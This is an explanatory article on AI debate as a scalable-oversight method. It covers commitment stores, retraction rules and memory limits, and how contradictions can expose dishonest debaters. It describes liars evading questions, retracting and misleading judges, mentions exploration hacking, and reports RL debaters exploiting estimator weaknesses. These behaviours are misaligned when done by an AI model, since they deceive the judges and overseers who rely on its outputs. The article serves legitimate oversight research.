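# Commitment tracking and memory limits in AI debate: when contradictions expose dishonest arguments

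## How does AI debate work, and why should a contradiction matter?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI models argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge knows less than either debater but picks the winner, which earns the reward during training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It addresses scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback on work that is too long or too difficult for people to check. Someone who could never find the mistake in a thousand-page proof may still be able to follow a dispute about one line of it, and debate gives the opposing model a reason to point to that line.

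The hope that debate will expose dishonest arguments rests partly on contradictions. A debater that invents facts has to keep them consistent with each other and with everything the opponent brings up. A judge can notice that two statements conflict without understanding the subject of either, but this takes memory, because someone has to have both statements in view.

### The game

In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole debate and picks the winner, perhaps after being told to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot both gain by agreeing to ignore each other's lies. Once a model is trained, users can ask it for an answer without running a debate.

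Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. The debate stays short because it follows only one of an enormous number of possible lines of argument.

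It also depends on Alice sticking with Alaska. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win immediately, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. Alice's opening answer is a *commitment*, a statement that others can hold a debater to because they asserted or conceded it, whether or not they believe it.

Each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. Neither has to argue the weaker case, whereas somebody usually does in a courtroom or debating club. Irving and colleagues see this as an advantage, because assigning a model the wrong side would train it to fool the judge. Experimenters often do assign one debater a false answer, but they do this for measurement. If the honest side beats every liar, a debater that can choose its answer has no reason to lie.

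### Honest equilibrium

The whole proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The hope is that, if this is true, both debaters tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium of the game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In an *honest equilibrium*, both strategies are honest.

Some notation makes the condition exact. Write W(a, b) for the probability that a debater playing strategy a beats a debater playing strategy b, and let h be an honest strategy. Two debaters playing h are in equilibrium if

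W(d, h) ≤ W(h, h)

for every other strategy d, including every dishonest one. When the debaters are equally strong and a coin flip decides who speaks first, W(h, h) is one half. So the condition comes down to this: no lie may beat an honest opponent more than half the time.

The inequality contains no term for what a debater values or believes. A debater in an honest equilibrium might have no regard for truth, and such a debater would start lying as soon as lying became the better strategy. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, therefore class the reasoning as an "incentives" argument. They also require that honesty still be the best reply for debaters with realistic limits on computation.

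The judge's habits also determine the values of W. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 as judge fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .068). If debates mislead a particular judge, training against that judge may well reward the wrong debater.

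A game can have an honest equilibrium that training never reaches. Buhl and colleagues worry about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. *When Debate Fails* reports more ordinary failures from using reinforcement learning to train prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns a probability to each. Although the rewards were matched to the theory with some care, the agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no information.

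Theorists have been trying to make it easier for an honest debater to win. In prover-estimator debate, every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but the reply may depend on the lie in complicated ways. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that covers the same class of problems and makes honesty a *dominant strategy*, meaning that an honest debater does best whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example, a claim is true if a majority of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice marks two thirds of the papers as supporting. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so at least one sixth of all the papers carry a false mark. Bob picks at random among the papers that Alice marked, and hits a false one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Ten independent picks would catch Alice about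 94% of the time. Bob doesn't need to know how Alice lies, as long as she can't change her marks after seeing his pick.

### What a contradiction proves

In a hypothetical debate, a judge with no medical training has to decide whether a trial showed that a drug works. Alice says that it did, and that no doctor knew which patients were taking the drug until the trial was over. Bob asks why the doctors lowered the dose for some patients in week three. Alice replies that the doctors saw which patients were on the drug and getting headaches, and lowered their doses.

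The judge cannot assess the trial, but can see that the doctors either knew in week three or did not, so at least one of Alice's statements is false. This contradiction does not settle the question the judge has to answer. If the first statement is false, the doctors' expectations may have influenced the result, and the trial is weak evidence. If the second is false, perhaps because Alice made up a reason for the dose change under pressure, the trial may be sound and the drug may work.

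*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds a testing method on this logic. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup and a lower chance of surviving the group stage. Someone who knows nothing about football can tell that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which. Long before machine learning, Socrates questioned people with a reputation for wisdom until they contradicted themselves, and often concluded that their original thesis was false. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) points out, that doesn't follow, since the fault could lie in the later answers, or in all of them. Socrates could fairly conclude only that the speaker did not know what he was talking about.

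That weaker conclusion is still useful to a judge, who only has to choose between two debaters. Its usefulness depends on how much more often liars contradict themselves than honest debaters do. For illustration, suppose liars contradict themselves in 30% of debates and honest debaters in 10%. By Bayes' rule, a contradiction then triples the odds that the speaker is lying, so a judge who started at even odds should now put the probability at 75%. If liars learn to be as consistent as honest debaters, the multiplier falls to one and a contradiction is no longer evidence of lying.

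Even honest debaters will sometimes contradict themselves. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, on 200,000 positions where rotating or mirroring the board cannot affect the outcome. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), its evaluation shifted by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them. These inconsistencies involved no deception. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might also detect lies, but they state that this requires assuming a model can stay consistent more easily when it tells the truth.

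Courts and legislatures have disagreed about whether two contradictory sworn statements are enough to convict a witness of lying. Under an older doctrine, quoted in an opinion from the Arkansas Courts, contradictory oaths "simply neutralize each other", so a perjury prosecutor needs further evidence of which one was false. Congress took a different approach for federal proceedings in 1970. Under the U.S. Code's *False declarations before grand jury or court*, a prosecutor who can prove two irreconcilable sworn statements on a material point need not specify which is false. The defendant can still argue that he believed each statement when he made it, and a prompt admission in the same proceeding can bar prosecution. Both rules require a record of the testimony.

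### How commitments trap a lie

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, brought this reasoning into the theory of AI debate. They imagine two debaters who disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, before a judge who can inspect only one pixel. The dog's advocate says that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. The cat's advocate says that the patch is a collar on an otherwise white cat. According to Kovařík and Carey, such an exchange continues until somebody makes a claim of one of these kinds:

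- a claim that conflicts with the debater's own answer, as when the cat's advocate admits that the patch is a dog's ear;
- a claim that conflicts with the debater's earlier commitments, as when the cat's advocate, having explained the patch as a collar, later denies that there is a patch;
- a claim specific enough for the judge to check, such as the colour of a particular pixel.

The three work together, as a simplified example from Irving and colleagues shows. There are 25 prime numbers up to 100, but Alice claims there are 26. Bob asks how many lie in each half of the range, and Alice must give two numbers that add up to 26 or contradict her first answer. The true counts are 15 and 10, so Alice says 15 and 11. Bob picks the upper half and asks again. Each time, Alice's commitment to the previous total forces her to give a false count for one of the smaller ranges, until she has to say that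 a single number, perhaps 91, is prime. The judge can check that claim by seeing that 91 is 7 times 13. Until then, the judge only has to add. If Alice could drop the 26 at the second question and answer 15 and 10, Bob's questions would never expose the lie.

Kovařík and Carey conclude that commitments "seem critical for the success of debate", because consistency should usually favour the side that describes the world accurately. They also conclude that debate needs what the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken calls *effect rules*, which specify how each new argument changes the debaters' commitments. In the picture example, the cat's advocate might say "that's a collar". Without a rule that settles whether this concedes that the patch is brown, the advocate can deny the colour two turns later and insist that it never said otherwise. Formal models of dialogue record each debater's current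 commitments in a commitment store.

They argue for this in their paper but prove no theorem about it. The model they analyse only lets debaters reveal true features of the world, because they reason that a debater who lies will lose if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test it. They list commitments among the plausible improvements left for later.

An experiment by Irving and colleagues measured how much a single commitment affects a debate. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. An honest player and a liar, who could both see the whole image, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. In one version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start. In the other, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

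| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the honest player moved first and the liar didn't have to commit to an answer, the honest player won just 51.0% of four-pixel games, barely above the break-even point for an honest equilibrium. Making the liar commit raised that to 83.8%. Players could only reveal true pixels, so they couldn't contradict themselves, and the experiment measures only the value of holding a liar to one answer. Verbal debate also needs a way to hold debaters to every statement after the first.

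### Who remembers what

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes what each participant sees as a *projection* of the complete message history, consisting of the messages that participant sent or received. A debater's next move can depend only on the question and its own projection, and the judge has a separate one. Nobody in this model forgets anything, but forgetting matters a great deal for contradictions. It helps to distinguish four kinds of memory, using the drug trial to show what each one does.

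Suppose Alice can no longer see her earlier statement about the doctors when Bob asks about it. If she was honest, she can go back to the trial report and will probably give the same account again. But the only source for an invented detail is the earlier statement, so forgetting it should hurt a lying Alice more. Cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent restored to an earlier point in the debate, relies on a similar difference between honest and dishonest debaters.

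The next rule to set is whether debaters can see each other's statements. Bob's question about week three only works as a trap because Bob has read what Alice said about the doctors. If the rules hide that statement, Bob may never think to ask. Irving and colleagues considered also letting each debater see the opponent's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute in front of a judge.

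Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements before a human judge who can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, this person can still judge the debate, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score. But if statement 60 contradicts statement 2, the judge never sees the two together. To point out the contradiction, Bob would have to quote statement 2, and Alice could dispute the quotation.

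An external record, such as a full transcript or a list of commitments, would settle that dispute. It is kept separately from both debaters, so it remains available even if they forget what they said. In the image experiment, the record had one entry, the digit that the liar had to name.

A memory limit can therefore help or hinder a liar, depending on which debater it applies to. If Alice cannot see her earlier statements, her lie is harder to maintain, but if Bob cannot see them, it is harder to expose. A designer cannot apply the limit only to the liar, because anyone who knew which debater was lying would not need the debate. Rules can only apply to roles, such as the debater who speaks first or the one answering a question, and in self-play, where a model trains against copies of itself, the same model takes every role in turn. Shortening both debaters' view of the transcript removes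 earlier statements that Alice needs to keep her story consistent and Bob needs as evidence against her.

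## What does a commitment store record, and when may a debater take a statement back?

Even if a transcript shows that Alice said no doctor knew which patients were taking the drug, she can reply that she no longer claims this. People correct slips and concede points in any serious argument, so a debater soon has to defend only some of what it has said, and the debate needs rules to track which statements those are.

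Logicians wrote such rules long before anyone proposed AI debate. The Australian logician Charles Hamblin gave the subject its modern form in *Fallacies* (1970). In his dialogues, each speaker has a *commitment store*, a list of the statements the other participants can currently hold that speaker to.

### Moves, replies and stores

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) describes the parts that these systems share. A *protocol* specifies which moves are legal at each point, effect rules specify how each move changes the commitment stores, and outcome rules decide who has won. Some systems add a *context*, which is fixed knowledge that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant laws in a court case. Each participant has a separate commitment store, and its contents can differ from what the participant believes. For example, a defendant who knows he is guilty can still be committed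 to the claim that he is innocent.

Most systems use some version of six moves. In the table, *p* is any statement and *S* is a set of reasons.

| Move | Change to the speaker's store | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|
| claim *p* | adds *p* | why *p*; concede *p*; claim the opposite |
| why *p* | none | *p* since *S*; retract *p* |
| *p* since *S* | adds the reasons in *S* | why, or concede, for any reason in *S* |
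| concede *p* | adds *p* | none |
| question *p* | none | claim *p*; claim the opposite; retract *p* |
| retract *p* | removes *p* | none |

A speaker can also use "retract" to answer a question without taking a position, in which case there is nothing to remove.

The dispute about the drug trial needs four statements:

- *works*: the drug works;
- *better*: the patients who took it improved more than the others;
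- *blind*: no doctor knew who was taking it until the trial was over;
- *saw*: in week three, the doctors saw who was taking it.

| Move | Alice's store | Bob's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice claims *works* | works | empty |
| 2. Bob asks why *works* | works | empty |
| 3. Alice argues *works* since *better* and *blind* | works, better, blind | empty |
| 4. Bob concedes *better* | works, better, blind | better |
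| 5. Bob questions *saw* | works, better, blind | better |
| 6. Alice claims *saw* | works, better, blind, saw | better |
| 7. Bob asks why *blind* | works, better, blind, saw | better |
| 8. Alice retracts *blind* | works, better, saw | better |

After move 6, Alice's store contains a contradiction. The update rules don't prevent this because they only add and remove what the speaker names. A program that compared the four labels wouldn't find the conflict without the additional information that doctors who saw the patients' treatment in week three knew about it before the end. That information has to come from the context or from another admission by Alice.

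At the end, *works* is still in her store, although she has withdrawn one of the two reasons for it. To notice this, a record-keeper has to know which statements supported which. *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) presents a system in Hamblin's tradition that keeps this information. Its stores hold unanswered challenges as well as statements, preserve the order in which things were said, and link each defended conclusion to the reason the speaker gave for it. A list of bare statements is easier to maintain, but it can't show which conclusions have lost support after a withdrawal.

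### Four ways to treat a contradiction

Suppose the dialogue stops after move 6, with both *blind* and *saw* in Alice's store. What happens next depends on whose rules she and Bob are using.

Under Hamblin's rules, she has done nothing illegal. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) describes the relevant moves in one of Hamblin's systems. If Alice's store contains both a statement and its negation, Bob can demand that she "resolve" the statement, and she must then choose one of the two to give up. But speakers may also announce "no commitment" to any statement, as often as they like, so Alice can withdraw a statement before Bob has been able to use it.

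Jim Mackenzie's 1979 system extends the demand to contradictions that are one inference away from a debater's stated commitments. It uses a deliberately weak logic of "immediate consequence" to reflect the limits of real reasoners. In Prakken's example, someone committed to *p*, to "if *p* then *q*" and to "if *q* then *r*" is immediately committed to *q* but not to *r*. If a contradiction is several inferences away, Bob has to get Alice to admit the intermediate steps one at a time before he can demand that she resolve it.

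Mackenzie also treats silence as consent. When Alice claims something, it enters both her store and Bob's, and it stays in Bob's until he challenges it. This gives debaters a reason to read carefully. The rule would be harsh in a debate where Bob sees only part of the transcript, because he would be committed to statements he never had a chance to dispute.

In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe adopted the demand to resolve and added that Alice can't withdraw a statement that her remaining commitments still imply. They also describe two kinds of dialogue. In the permissive kind, people explore what they disagree about and may change their minds. The rigorous kind tests a single point, and nobody may retract anything until it is over. If Alice refuses to admit something that Bob thinks her position implies, he can demand a rigorous dialogue about it within the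 permissive one. If he wins, she has to concede the point, and she can retract it later only by giving up at least one of the concessions he used to establish it.

In Prakken's 2000 system, every move must leave the speaker's store consistent, so Alice must retract *blind* before she can claim *saw*.

This design may help a liar the most of the four, even though it seems the strictest. If the software rejects move 6 as illegal, Alice finds out that "yes" creates a contradiction before the judge has seen her answer, so she can say "no" instead and keep her store consistent. A judge who wants to use contradictions as evidence needs to see them, as Hamblin's and Mackenzie's rules allow, or at least needs a log of the moves the software rejected.

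The designs also differ in how they penalize a retraction. Mackenzie doesn't define winning or losing, so his system has no penalty. In what Prakken calls *pure persuasion*, commitments alone decide the outcome: the debater who made the main claim loses by retracting it and wins if the opponent concedes it. Irving and colleagues apply the same principle when they say that Bob should win as soon as Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii.

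AI debate as a whole doesn't fit this description, because a judge picks the winner. Prakken compares dialogues with an outside decision-maker to criminal trials, where a court can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence to the end. A debater can likewise lose while refusing to retract, and retracting a statement loses the debate only if the designer makes that a rule or the judge counts it against the debater.

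### The problem of retraction

Krabbe describes a frustrating opponent who admits a premise, waits while the other side builds an argument on it, and goes back to doubting the premise once the conclusion is in sight. Krabbe points out that an accurate record doesn't protect against this, because the opponent withdraws commitments the other side's case relies on without denying that he made them.

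A ban on retraction would be worse. A dispute can end only when somebody gives up a claim or a doubt, so every successful discussion contains a retraction. Holding on to a statement despite good arguments against it is unreasonable. And speakers who have contradicted themselves can resolve the contradiction only by withdrawing something.

In the dispute about prime numbers, Bob's questions have driven Alice from her false total of 26 to the claim that 91 is prime, which the judge can see is false. If Alice may withdraw freely, she can admit that 91 was a mistake, keep her total of 26, and say that the missing prime must be in some other range. Bob then has to start searching again. Since 75 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are not prime, she has 74 others she could falsely call prime, even if she may never repeat a withdrawn claim. If the debate has a fixed length, she only has to keep doing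 this until it ends.

Now suppose Alice is honest and correctly claims 25, but mistakenly says there are seven primes from 51 to 75 and three from 76 to 100, when there are six and four. The sum is still ten, so the mistake goes unnoticed until Bob asks about the numbers from 51 to 75 and she can't find a seventh prime. Under a ban on retraction she loses, although her main claim is true. If she may correct herself, she changes the counts to six and four, which are correct and still sum to ten.

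The honest Alice needs one correction for each slip, while the liar needs a new one every time Bob corners her. Allowing a handful of corrections in this example would protect the honest Alice and still let Bob beat the liar, because he can trace every false count down to a number the judge can check. Few real disputes are this orderly, and when two debaters each take back one statement, the judge often can't tell which one was fixing a slip.

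### Different rules for different commitments

Krabbe's own solution is to let the rule for retraction vary with the type of dialogue and the type of commitment.

His running example is an argument about whether the fine skating weather will last. Peter says it will, because the almanac predicts it. Both claims are *assertions*, which Peter has to defend if Olga asks. He can retract one without explaining himself, because he is giving in, but he loses the argument it belonged to, or the whole dispute if it was his opening thesis.

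If Olga agrees that the almanac forecasts good weather, she has made only a *concession*. Peter may use it in his argument, but he can't demand that she prove it. Krabbe sorts concessions by how hard they are to take back:

- A *free concession* is one that Olga can withdraw without giving a reason, at least in a permissive dialogue.
- A *presumption* is something that people normally take for granted, such as the general reliability of the almanac. She can withdraw it only if she explains what is different this time.
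- An *axiom* is a point that both sides have agreed to treat as settled. Anyone who rejects it has left the discussion.

Walton and Krabbe also describe commitments that nobody has stated, which they call *dark-side commitments*. These are convictions that others can infer from a person's background and behaviour, including things said on other occasions, and the person may be unaware of them. For example, Peter might remind Olga that she has always trusted the almanac completely and that her whole position depends on it. Krabbe suggests that once she admits this, she may not take it back for the rest of the dialogue.

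In an AI debate, this scheme would deal sensibly with the opening answer, which a debater can't retract without losing. It would also let the debaters agree on some background facts as axioms, which neither could dispute later if it began to lose.

Krabbe's rule for premises, which lets a debater withdraw one without saying why, is less suitable for AI debate. In one of his dialogues, Olga asks what good the almanac is, and Peter admits that it may not be much good and points her to some weather reports instead. Losing an argument weakens Peter's case, since he presumably has only so many, but it does little harm to the case of a language model that can produce another plausible argument in seconds. Letting Peter drop the almanac without explanation makes sense when two people are trying to convince each other, because Olga has got what she wanted. But a judge who is trying to work out which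 debater is lying loses what may be the best evidence available, the reason for the withdrawal. For that judge, it would be better to require an explanation whenever a debater withdraws a premise, as Krabbe does for presumptions.

Dark-side commitments are even harder to handle. Prakken leaves them out of his comparison of systems because a commitment is difficult to model computationally when even its owner may not know about it. For an AI debater, the nearest equivalent might be what the same model has said in other conversations. Using those statements would require a record of much more than the debate, and some way to decide which statements count.

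Krabbe doesn't claim to have proved his distinctions necessary, and he concedes that the idea of a "satisfactory" set of rules is too vague for such a proof. His scheme is also hard to run, because whoever keeps the stores must label each entry as an assertion, a presumption or something else, and the debaters will have an interest in disputing the labels.

### What falls when a premise goes

At move 8, the rules removed only *blind* from Alice's store. Krabbe would remove more. *Better* supported *works* only in combination with *blind*, because if the doctors knew who was getting the drug, their expectations could explain the improvement. When a speaker withdraws one premise of such a linked argument, Krabbe would also remove the other premises and any reasons the speaker gave for the withdrawn one. Alice's store would then contain only *works* and *saw*. *Works*, her main claim, would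 have no support, and Bob could ask for some.

Walton and Krabbe call this *internal stability adjustment*. It saves the debaters from arguing about what is left of an abandoned argument. Their original rule went too far, as Krabbe acknowledges in a note crediting a comment by Chris Reed. If Alice had offered a laboratory result as a separate reason to think the drug works, withdrawing *blind* should not affect that reason.

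Withdrawals can also spread in the opposite direction, from conclusions to premises. Suppose Alice is committed to three statements: the trial was blind; if it was blind, the doctors' hopes didn't affect the result; and their hopes didn't affect the result. Bob gets her to withdraw the last one. Deleting it isn't enough, because the other two still imply it. She has to give up one of those as well, and logic doesn't determine which.

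Philosophers and computer scientists study the same difficulty under the name of *belief revision*. The classic theory, AGM (after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), describes how an ideally rational believer adds beliefs to a set (expansion) or removes them (contraction). Girle (1997) argues in *Belief Sets and Commitment Stores* that withdrawing a commitment and contracting a set of beliefs are "essentially the same process", and that removal is the difficult part in both fields. A common approach in belief revision is to rank beliefs by how entrenched they are and give up the least entrenched.

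The logic is the same for a debater as for an ideal believer, but the motives differ. An ideal believer wants to keep whatever is best supported, while Alice wants to win. If she chooses which statement to take back, she will give up the one she needs least, and if she is lying, she will prefer to keep the one the judge can't check. The rules could let Bob choose instead, but then a dishonest Bob could force an honest Alice to abandon her best evidence. It is probably safest to let Alice choose and to show the judge both options.

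### Questions that lead somewhere

Most formal dialogues start with a claim and work back to its reasons. Bob asks why, Alice gives a reason, and Bob asks why again. In cross-examination, the questioner gets the reasons admitted first and then draws the conclusion. In Prakken's example, a witness says that a suspect was at home with him on the day of the crime. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether it was the summer holiday, and then whether all students are away during the holiday. The purpose of the earlier questions becomes clear only with the last one. Prakken's framework can't represent this exchange properly, because it requires every move to reply openly to an earlier one.

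Caminada, in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, proposes a move called "but-then" for this kind of questioning. In one example, a politician claims that there will be a lasting tax cut. His opponent asks, "But then won't there be a budget deficit?", and he concedes that there will. The opponent then asks whether the deficit will bring a fine from Brussels, and he concedes that too. This would leave no money for the tax cut, so he has refuted himself. In another version, he escapes at the second step by arguing that the European Union will not enforce its deficit rule because France and Germany are breaking it too.

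A questioner could get the same result with Mackenzie's rules, but would first have to claim that deficits lead to fines and defend that claim if challenged. With "but-then", the person answering has to explain instead why the step doesn't follow. Caminada thinks this is fair when both sides already accept the principle involved, as two lawyers accept the law of their jurisdiction.

The "but-then" move could easily be unfair in a debate. Debaters take turns asking and answering, so a dishonest one could also put dubious "but-then" steps to an honest opponent, who would have to use its limited space to refute them. If a protocol included this move, it would make sense to restrict it to principles both debaters had accepted in advance.

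The move also complicates the stores. Bob claims that the earlier statements commit Alice, or in this case the politician, to there being a fine, but he doesn't claim himself that there will be one. Caminada therefore records a nested commitment, in which Bob is committed to the claim that the other speaker is committed. Two debaters can agree on every word of the transcript and still disagree about such an entry.

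### "I never said that"

Suppose that Alice doesn't retract *blind* but denies ever saying it. Venant and Asher (2015), in *Dynamics of Public Commitments in Dialogue*, show that she hasn't contradicted herself.

C(*p*) means "Alice is committed to *p*". When she said that the trial was blind, C(*blind*) became true. When she denies having said so, she also becomes committed to the claim that C(*blind*) is false. Her store now holds *blind* and "I am not committed to *blind*", which could both be true, since one is about the trial and the other is about her. In *OK or not OK?*, Asher and Venant say of such a player that she "lies, but she is consistent". Alice's denial is false, but it doesn't contradict anything else in her store.

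Bob can try to close this gap by getting her to confirm that she said it, but she can then deny the confirmation, and any further confirmation after that. Her denial becomes inconsistent only when the commitment is *common*, meaning that all the participants are committed to her having made it, all are committed to that fact, and so on without end. Each "OK" from Bob adds only one level, so in Venant and Asher's model no finite number of them is enough.

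Conversations do seem to reach this point, however, and Venant and Asher suggest that a particular kind of question gets them there. In their example, a man under interrogation says that he had no account at a certain bank. The questioner acknowledges the answer, names the bank as Credit Suisse, and asks him to confirm what he has just said. If he says yes, they propose, the commitment becomes common at once. This is their interpretation of the exchange and is not derived from the logic, but it matches the way lawyers get a witness to commit to an answer. Such a question also gives the witness fewer chances to claim later that an ambiguous answer meant something else.

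A transcript that both debaters and the judge can read should have much the same effect, if the rules stipulate that the transcript is correct. Hiding earlier turns weakens this effect, because a debater who can't see its own statement might deny making it in good faith, and an opponent who can't see the statement either can't quote it.

A speaker may be able to revise even a common commitment. In the example, the man answers the confirming question by apologising and admitting that he did have an account. Venant and Asher point out that if speakers can correct themselves without limit, no opponent can secure a lasting commitment to anything except a logical truth. They think the need to stay credible restrains speakers, because each correction calls for an explanation and a speaker eventually runs out of explanations. In a debate, that restraint depends on the judge remembering how many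 times Alice has changed her story.

### A game without retraction

Medieval logicians studied disputations in which nobody could take back a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* describes one type, common in the fourteenth century, in which an opponent began by giving the respondent a statement to defend, called the *positum*. It was usually false, and both knew it. The opponent then put forward other statements one by one, and the respondent had to grant or deny each without being led into contradiction.

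Walter Burley wrote down the standard rules in about 1302. The respondent must grant whatever follows from the positum together with his earlier answers, and deny whatever conflicts with them. If a statement does neither, he answers according to the facts. Suppose the positum is "You are in Rome", and the respondent is neither in Rome nor a bishop. The opponent puts forward "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop". The positum doesn't settle whether this is true, so the respondent goes by the facts and grants it, since he is not in Rome. The opponent then puts forward "You are a bishop". The respondent must grant this too, because it follows from the positum and his last answer.

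If the opponent had asked about the bishop first, the respondent would have denied it. The order matters because each answer becomes a commitment that limits later answers. Under Burley's rules, a respondent who has expressed doubt about a statement may later grant or deny it, but can never deny a statement they have granted (Read, 2013, *Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles*). When Hamblin modelled the game, he gave the respondent a commitment store that only grows. Pavlova (2017) sets out this model formally in *What Hamblin's Formal Dialectic Tells About the Medieval Logical Disputation*.

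Even under these strict rules, a respondent can always defend a false positum without contradicting himself, as long as the positum is possible. Read gives the argument, following Catarina Dutilh Novaes. The positum is consistent on its own. At each step, the respondent accepts something his commitments already imply, rejects something they rule out, or adds an answer they leave open. None of these moves can make a consistent set inconsistent, so a respondent who makes no mistakes will never contradict himself. He does have to accept further falsehoods, as when he had to grant that he was a bishop in order to maintain that he was in Rome.

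A respondent who fails does so through bad logic or bad memory. Read quotes a treatise from the 1330s that cites Aristotle's advice to put forward so many statements that the respondent loses track of his answers. The treatise adds that "it is important for a liar to have a good memory", and that a good respondent needs one too.

Roger Swyneshed, writing in the early 1330s, proposed rules under which the respondent has to remember only one sentence, the positum. If a statement neither follows from the positum nor conflicts with it, the respondent answers according to the facts, whatever he has said before. The order of the questions therefore no longer matters.

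Under Swyneshed's rules, the respondent must sometimes grant two statements but deny their conjunction, a strange result that Swyneshed accepted. Suppose the positum is "You are in Rome", and the respondent is neither in Rome nor a bishop. He must grant "You are in Rome" because it is the positum, and "You are not a bishop" because it is true. But he must deny "You are in Rome and you are not a bishop", because it is false and doesn't follow from the positum alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such clashes arise only when the respondent answers one statement on the basis of the positum and another on the basis of the facts. Dutilh Novaes, in *Roger Swyneshed's obligationes*, considers whether Swyneshed's version was a different game, one that tests whether the respondent can recognise what follows from what.

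The difference is decisive for a questioner trying to catch a liar. Bob's questions about the trial work only because Alice remains bound by her earlier answers. If the rules held her only to her opening claim that the drug works, she could say that no doctor knew who was taking it, then later say that the doctors saw who was taking it, without breaking any rule. Some logicians adopted Swyneshed's approach, but by the end of the fourteenth century most had returned to Burley's.

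## How do debaters dodge contradictions, and does questioning a memory-erased copy stop them?

Unlike a medieval respondent, who had to answer, someone arguing in ordinary prose can ignore a question, answer a slightly different one, or use an ambiguous phrase and decide later which meaning to defend. These tactics keep contradictions off the record, so keeping a better record doesn't expose them.

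A team at OpenAI encountered all of these tricks in the second half of 2019, in debates where people played the AI systems (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). The team wanted rules that would let a layperson get correct answers from experts. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson would encourage lazy and wrong answers, and training a model on a layperson's approval would create the same incentive.

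### The physics debates

Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued about it before a judge who didn't understand it. One had to defend the correct answer honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and was free to deceive. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, counterintuitive problems that need little mathematics. One is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to read the debate and decide within ten minutes, and to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

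The team had started with a more modest plan, which was to compare crowd workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers tended to rush. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, and the results were still unreliable. After that, the team stopped looking for small statistical improvements. They wanted rules that made lying feel like a fundamental disadvantage to everyone involved, and a 90% target was also much quicker to test.

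When choosing questions, the team dropped one about the odd behaviour of slinkies. Videos showed clearly what happens, but none of the debaters or experimenters could easily explain why, so an honest debater would have had no explanation for the judge to check.

The published account describes a process closer to trial and error than to a controlled study. The team ran debates, looked for a way the liar could win, changed the rules and tried again, and they give no success rates for any version of the rules. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this work. The debates are good evidence about which tricks work, since a trick has to succeed only a few times to be a problem, but much weaker evidence that any particular rule stops a trick.

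### Questions that never get answered

In the early debates, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The honest debater's best plan was to find the flawed step in the other side's argument and keep the discussion there. Dishonest debaters often avoided this by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them, or complaining that they were too vague to answer. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater stalled by asking, "What do you mean by the density varying?" and then changed the subject with another question.

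Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. Many debates turned into two people repeating slightly different versions of their best argument. The judges had the whole transcript but no list of open questions. A commitment store provides that list if it also records unanswered challenges.

Some liars took control of the discussion earlier, by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making statements that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. If the liar presented this case well, the honest debater could spend the whole debate attacking it, which seemed to go worse than when the honest debater built a case.

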